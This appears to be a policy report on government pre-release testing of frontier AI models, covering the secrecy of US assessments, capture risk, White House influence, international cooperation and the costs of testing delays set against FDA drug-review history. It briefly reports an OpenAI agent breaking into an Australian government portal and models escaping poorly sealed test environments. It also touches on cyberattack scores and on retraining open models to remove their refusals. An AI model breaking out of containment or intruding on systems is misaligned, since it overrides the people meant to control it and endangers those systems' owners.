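Security alone doesn't justify withholding nearly all of the US centre's assessments. Some findings are worth keeping private, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and officials may not want rivals to know what they can measure. But UK AISI publishes detailed cyber results on the leading American models while withholding the most dangerous details, and the US centre could presumably do the same.

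### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

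Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. Its leaders keep whatever powers they have in their own agencies, but the Force cannot order a company to submit a model. Another president could abolish it without asking Congress.

The government's plans for testing are vague but potentially important. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. He suggests outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. CAISSI would be an obvious choice for those checks, but Kupor does not appear to have given it that job. The deadlines that companies agreed with the task force on 3 December concern the companies'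 own controls and auditors.

The choice of leaders also affects which risks get attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that appointing Clayton and Michael makes model safety look like a matter for national security officials working in secret. He fears that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will get less attention. Ferguson's agency works on consumer protection, which partly answers his concern but doesn't address the secrecy.

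### Can an institute criticise the companies it depends on?

Even if all its staff are honest, an institute that depends on voluntary access can have a problem similar to capture, which people usually associate with officials who do favours for an industry.

Suppose an institute expects a developer to let it test ten unreleased models over the next few years. It finds something that would embarrass the developer, and thinks publishing it would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing all ten tests. Publishing would then mean losing two tests on average. Even an institute that cares only about public safety might withhold any finding it considers less valuable than two future tests. If the law guaranteed access, the institute would not have this reason to withhold findings.

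There is little public evidence that this has happened. OpenAI still gave UK AISI GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November, after the institute's damaging report on GPT-6 Astra in September. No developer is publicly known to have cut off a government institute because of a published finding. But outsiders wouldn't know if an institute had softened or left out a finding, so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring.

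Developers can also choose other evaluators now. Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the access of the private evaluators they invite, or do without them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in AP's story what role that leaves for government testing. A company that can show customers a private evaluation has less need for a government one. CAISI's best argument for its role is that it can use classified knowledge that private evaluators usually lack.

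OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This is poor evidence of whether the centre is independent, because a company could benefit from a captured institute or from a competent one whose approval customers trusted. Whether OpenAI still supported the centre after a damaging report would be better evidence.

### Staff from the companies under test

Both governments recruit from the developers whose models they test. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, heads AI safety at the American centre. UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and opened an office in San Francisco in 2024 partly to recruit more specialists.

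Evaluators who used to work at AI companies know how those companies train models and where there may be problems. They may also have friends at their former company, own shares in it or hope to return. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid angering people there, even if she never consciously changes a result.

The evidence for this threat mostly shows that officials have opportunities to favor companies. The movement of staff is well documented, but there is no public case of an official changing a test to help a past or future employer. Working at a company also doesn't make someone its defender. Christiano, for example, has spent much of his career warning about the risks of advanced AI.

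Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring private auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they also propose waiting periods. Disclosure would suit government institutes too, because it takes little effort and doesn't reduce the number of people they can hire. Long waiting periods are more difficult, because someone who had to leave the industry for two years before joining an institute would arrive with outdated knowledge, and few would wait that long. It makes more sense to keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a year and let them work on others immediately.

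Burns's removal shows the opposite danger, that specialists from an unpopular company will hesitate to join if officials treat their experience there as disloyalty. The centre would then lose people for political reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest.

### Is closeness to the White House a threat?

Political direction is the best-documented threat to the American centre. The White House dismissed a director, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing. Two former officials told AP anonymously that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA had reported in October that some of the centre's officials were to move to that office.

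Critics told AP that the White House might alter findings or play them down to help the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has altered any. But the reporting arrangement is informal, so outsiders can't tell who may ask for changes or whether anyone keeps a record of them. Few reports are published, so they also can't compare what the testers wrote with what ministers and companies said about it.

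Others see an advantage in the new arrangement, because staff near the president may get more attention and money. Their argument has some merit, since technical advice is of limited use if it doesn't reach the people who decide. In June, when CAISI was further from the White House, the decision on Fable 5 went ahead with little regard for CAISI's tests.

Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Even with these links, it still publishes results that embarrass companies.

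So closeness need not stop an institute from speaking publicly, but the American case has yet to show the promised benefits. In November, AP still reported the centre's budget as $10 million. Better evidence would be an increase in the next budget and officials citing the centre's findings when they restrict or approve a model. If the centre gains influence but still can't publish, the public will have to trust the White House's summary of its work.

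Writing its tasks into law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff. That would not by itself have kept Burns in the job, because a law can list an institute's duties and still let the White House dismiss its director at will. To protect the findings even when the director changes, Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of every completed assessment within a set time, and to record who withheld any part of it and why.

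Moving the centre to another department might help less. The Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a profitable product is unsafe. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered the Departments of Energy, State or War (the Pentagon) instead. But each of those has its own priorities, and they all answer to the same president.

### Countries without a frontier developer

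Most countries have even less influence than the American centre. They have no leading developer to regulate, tax or invite to a meeting with the head of government, though their citizens use the same models. Even the UK tests mainly American products. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, the ban, read literally, covered British testers too.

Governments try to make up for this by working together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has no power to demand access to a model, so it mainly compares and improves testing methods.

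Its members have run three joint exercises that show what this can achieve:

- In 2024, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They looked at academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could affect the results.
- In 2025, a larger group tested the safeguards of two models with public weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Protection varied with the language and the type of harm. Automatic graders were not always reliable, so people had to check their work.
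- In July 2025 the members published an exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. Its purpose was to improve the tests rather than to rank the models.

The second exercise is the best argument for the Network. A company in California may not notice that its safeguards work worse in Telugu, and a British institute might not either. Countries without frontier developers can contribute language skills and local knowledge that the richer institutes lack.

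The work on agents deals with an unsolved problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made in the process. If countries solve this separately, their results will be hard to compare.

Governments also make bilateral agreements. The UK and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026 under which their institutes are to share information on the abilities of frontier models, compare testing methods and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum also makes staff exchanges possible. These may be the most useful part for Australia's institute, which was "currently being established" at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview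 of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

Neither summary mentions shared access to models, which the American and British institutes promised each other in 2024. UK AISI may not be free to offer it, because a developer that gives one government access to a model has not thereby agreed to give it to another. Confidentiality terms could also stop UK AISI from passing on an alarming result before the developer has published it.

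The memorandum came less than a month before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but it could not have helped much because the delays were at OpenAI and inside the Australian government. Better communication there would have saved more time than a foreign agreement.

### What can they learn without early access?

An institute without early access can learn a great deal about models with public weights, because it can run and alter them on its own computers. Kimi K3 is a good example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main results of the joint British and American assessment:

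| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 flaws in a part of the Chrome browser | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Any competent institute with enough computing power could have found this out after the weights were released. The right-hand column would have been harder to produce, because the testers had the safeguards on the closed American models switched off, which customers can't do.

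Open models also give a delayed picture of what closed ones can do. UK AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind. If both kinds improve at the same steady rate, and the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one. A government without early access can use this to get a rough idea of what a new closed model might do, but it would not be warned about a particular one.

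For closed models, such an institute can test the public version. It can check whether the safeguards work in local languages, whether the model gives wrong advice about local law or medicine, and how easily users can bypass its restrictions. These tests are useful because this is the version most people will use. However, the institute can start testing only after release, when attackers also have access.

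The secure enclaves Singapore has tried could narrow the gap. A developer worried about sending its weights to seven governments might instead let their seven institutes send questions to the model on one protected machine. The developer would still have to agree, and small countries can offer it less than the United States can. Small countries would have more influence if they negotiated together, for example by all requiring early tests of any AI system sold to their public services.

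## Does government testing slow innovation?

Testing before release may delay a model's launch, take up staff and computing power, and expose the developer's secrets. It may also burden companies more if they are small or publish their models' weights. Delay is the easiest of these effects to estimate, because outsiders can see when models come out and how long they stay ahead.

### What does a 30-day wait cost?

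Rivals now overtake a leading model quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score, GPT-4 led for about a year and OpenAI's o1 for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

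Under Executive Order 14409, officials can have a model for up to 30 days. Suppose a company could launch its model on day 0 and a rival would overtake it on day 49.

| Government test | Company launches | Rival overtakes | Lead | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 days | – |
| 30 days, after the model is finished, for this company only | Day 30 | Day 49 | 19 days | 61% |
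| 30 days, of which 20 overlap with the company's own checks | Day 10 | Day 49 | 39 days | 20% |
| 4 days, after the model is finished | Day 4 | Day 49 | 45 days | 8% |
| 30 days, for both companies | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 days | 0% |

The 61% figure is close to a worst case for a typical lead. The index also measures ability rather than sales, and few customers switch suppliers every time another model moves ahead by a point.

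If both companies wait, neither loses ground to the other, but their customers get each model a month late. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The delay need not grow over time, because developers can work on the next model while officials test the current one. It would grow if a company needed the revenue or user feedback from one model to build the next.

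It is only partly realistic to expect testing to delay all developers equally. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in May, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts every major American frontier lab as taking part in voluntary testing. Chinese developers don't submit unreleased models to the American testing centre.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company spent several weeks before the launch looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, so much of that month probably overlapped with work it would have done anyway. The clearer delay came afterwards, when officials limited the launch to around 20 partners for about 12 days. That was a quarter of a seven-week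 lead, although the partners could use the model in the meantime.

OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from businesses and from people who defend computer networks, and shouldn't become the long-term default. A limited launch can still help some defenders. Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before offering it to the public. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before that model. Epoch AI thinks AI probably caused the increase, but the number of disclosures doesn't show how many attacks were prevented.

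### Staff, computing power and secrets

The computing cost of official tests looks small beside what companies spend on their own tests. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. UK AISI's 12 attacks on the Zero Energy network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 at the median price per run, not counting the staff who built the network and checked the results.

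Staff time is probably the larger expense, but developers say little about it. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, dedicated teams for joint research, and "a significant compute allocation", but gave no numbers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to arrange security clearances and procedures for protecting intellectual property before a review starts. Few engineers understand a new model well enough to help the evaluators, and its developer needs those same engineers most for its own work.

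Safeguards can burden a company's customers and its other teams even without government testing. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving them from other teams. It also set the model's filters to block far more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. A company worried about misuse might have made both decisions without any government test.

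Leaked secrets are a different kind of risk because most tests would do no harm, but a single leak could be ruinous. A short record isn't enough to tell how likely a leak is. Even if none of CAISI's first 40 evaluations leaked anything, the 95% interval for the true leak rate would extend to almost 9% per evaluation.

### What happened when drug reviews got faster

Government testing of AI is too new to show a long-term effect on innovation, but drug review has a longer record. Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews. The fees paid for more reviewers, and staff at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,408 in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*.

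*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) analysed 662 drug approvals. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They were already falling before the Acts introduced user fees, and the earlier trend would have brought them to 20.4 months. Berndt and colleagues estimate that the Acts account for the other 6.2 months, nearly two-thirds of the fall.

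More staff seem to be why the FDA's drug reviews got faster. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source.

Faster approval also seems to have encouraged research, but not by much. *FDA New Drug Approval Times, Prescription Drug User Fees, and R&D Spending*, a working paper, estimates that a 10% cut in approval times raises research spending by 1.7%. On that basis, the fall from 20.4 to 14.2 months would have raised spending by about 5%. The evidence is thin, since the published version, by Vernon, Golec and colleagues (2009), covers only seven large American companies in the 1990s. Drugs also did not necessarily reach patients sooner. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee Era* (2000) found that the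 total time to bring a drug to market had hardly changed. Approval comes after years of laboratory work and trials, and delays in those stages can cancel out the time saved in approval.

The FDA's review deadlines may have made approved drugs less safe. Many approvals came just before the deadline, according to a study described by the Harvard News Office (2008). Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that drugs approved in the two months before the deadline were four to five times as likely to later need withdrawal or a serious warning as drugs approved at other times. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The wider evidence on whether faster reviews harm patients is mixed.

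The most useful lesson for AI is that a government can shorten reviews by paying for more reviewers. Ten annual fees of $1 million would double the American testing centre's regular budget. But critics of the FDA's fees have long complained that industry money made the agency too quick to approve products, and an AI testing centre funded this way would face the same suspicion.

Officials also have an incentive to be slow. Berndt and colleagues cite research suggesting that FDA staff fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, because Congress punishes the first mistake and few people notice the second. An official who tests AI models would be in a similar position. A cyberattack using a model she had tested would be front-page news, but nobody would report that a hospital could have repaired its network a month sooner if the model had been released earlier.

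The figures for drug reviews don't apply directly to AI. A drug may sell under patent for a decade or more, so a month's delay takes up a much smaller share of its maker's lead than of an AI developer's. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while the executive order lets a company launch its model whatever officials find. Evaluators should therefore feel less pressure to approve a model by a deadline, although they might still rush their work in the last few days. Drug reviewers can also rely on trials that measure effects on patients, but AI evaluators have no equally established way to measure harm.

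### Can testing help innovation?

Supporters of testing argue that it saves time in the long run by preventing accidents that halt work. After accidents in the summer of 2026, a pause at Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI is spending over $15 million every 30 days to search for further incidents. A test that prevented such an accident could easily save more money than it cost.

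But those accidents happened during tests, when models escaped from environments that their makers had not sealed properly. A government review shortly before launch would often have come too late, and one of the summer's incidents happened in UK AISI's own test. Better checks on the test environments would have done more to prevent the accidents. Anthropic's pause is therefore good evidence that accidents slow companies down, but it only weakly supports the claim that more testing before release would prevent them.

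Fable 5 is an awkward case for supporters of government testing too, because it was unavailable for 18 days soon after its launch even though the American and British governments had helped test its safeguards. Anthropic responded by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a lasting and transparent process for releases. Under such a process, companies could plan for a known wait more easily than they can for a sudden order.

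The other argument is that buyers will adopt AI faster if they trust it. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, which can't easily test a frontier model themselves and have much to lose from a bad one. It is harder to demonstrate, because a researcher would need to compare sales of similar models with and without government tests, and most leading American developers now take part in testing. The American centre also publishes few assessments, which limits how much its work can increase customers' confidence.

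### Does testing favour large companies?

A cost that hardly affects a large company may be serious for a small one. If preparing for a classified test costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue, while one with $100 million spends 5%. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline the American review may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming trusted partners.

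Large companies also help write the standards. Anthropic's partners in drafting the jailbreak scale include some of the world's biggest, and Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. If a future standard required such a team, every developer would need at least five people working 40 hours a week to keep one person on duty at all times. These companies know the problem well, but they have little reason to notice which requirements a 30-person firm could not meet.

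Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that the government could use its say over early access against companies that have quarrelled with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A large company can afford a long legal fight with the government, as Anthropic has shown, but a start-up may run out of money before the case ends.

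The usual reply is that the review applies only to models above a capability threshold, which most small developers never reach. This protects them for now, but Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. If officials leave the threshold where it is, developers with far smaller budgets may soon cross it. Raising it would spare them, but would also exempt models that officials had considered dangerous a few months earlier.

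Public funding is a more lasting answer. The American and British institutes already test at public expense, and a government that introduced fees could exempt small companies, as the FDA does. The FDA's fee for a drug application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004, but small firms could get a waiver.

Shared tools also help. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free and open source, so small developers don't have to write their own. But Inspect doesn't provide computing power, expert staff or classified questions, which small companies are least able to supply themselves.

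### Models that nobody can recall

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* sets out a way to weigh speed against safety that also applies to AI. A long review reduces the value of a good drug because patients have to wait for it, while a harmful drug does more damage the longer it stays on the market. Early release is therefore less risky if regulators can withdraw a bad product quickly.

A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but it can't recall published weights or make anyone install a fix. To illustrate why this matters with invented figures, suppose a new model brings its users benefits worth $10 million a day, so delaying its release for a 30-day test costs $300 million. There is a 1% chance that the model has a fault the test would find, which would otherwise cause $100 million of damage a day.

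| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How long the fault does damage | 18 days, until the company switches the model off | 2 years, while copies remain in use |
| Damage if the fault exists | $1.8 billion | $73 billion |
| Expected damage that the test prevents | $18 million | $730 million |
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $300 million | $300 million |

The test is worth the full delay only for the open-weight model. For the closed model, it is worth doing if it adds less than two days, which is possible when it runs alongside the company's own checks. The example assumes damage is the same every day. If a model could cause a disaster on its first day, testing a closed model would be worth a longer wait.

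Models that people can download also need a different kind of test. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, so evaluators learn little from testing its safeguards. They need to find out what the model can do after a serious attempt to remove those safeguards, which takes more time and skill than asking it questions.

A developer can reduce the delay by offering the model over the internet first and publishing the weights after the test. Most customers could then use it immediately, and the developer could still withdraw it. Researchers and businesses that need their own copy would have to wait.

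The American framework reportedly reviews closed models and leaves out open ones, the opposite of what the example suggests. Competition is a reason to be cautious about changing this. If the best American open-weight models are four months behind the closed frontier, a 30-day wait would put them five months behind, while Chinese developers could publish theirs without waiting. Businesses might then build on Chinese models that no government had tested before release. Starting a short test while the developer still offers the model only over the internet would lower that risk, and officials could reserve the full 30 days for open models that show signs of a serious new danger.
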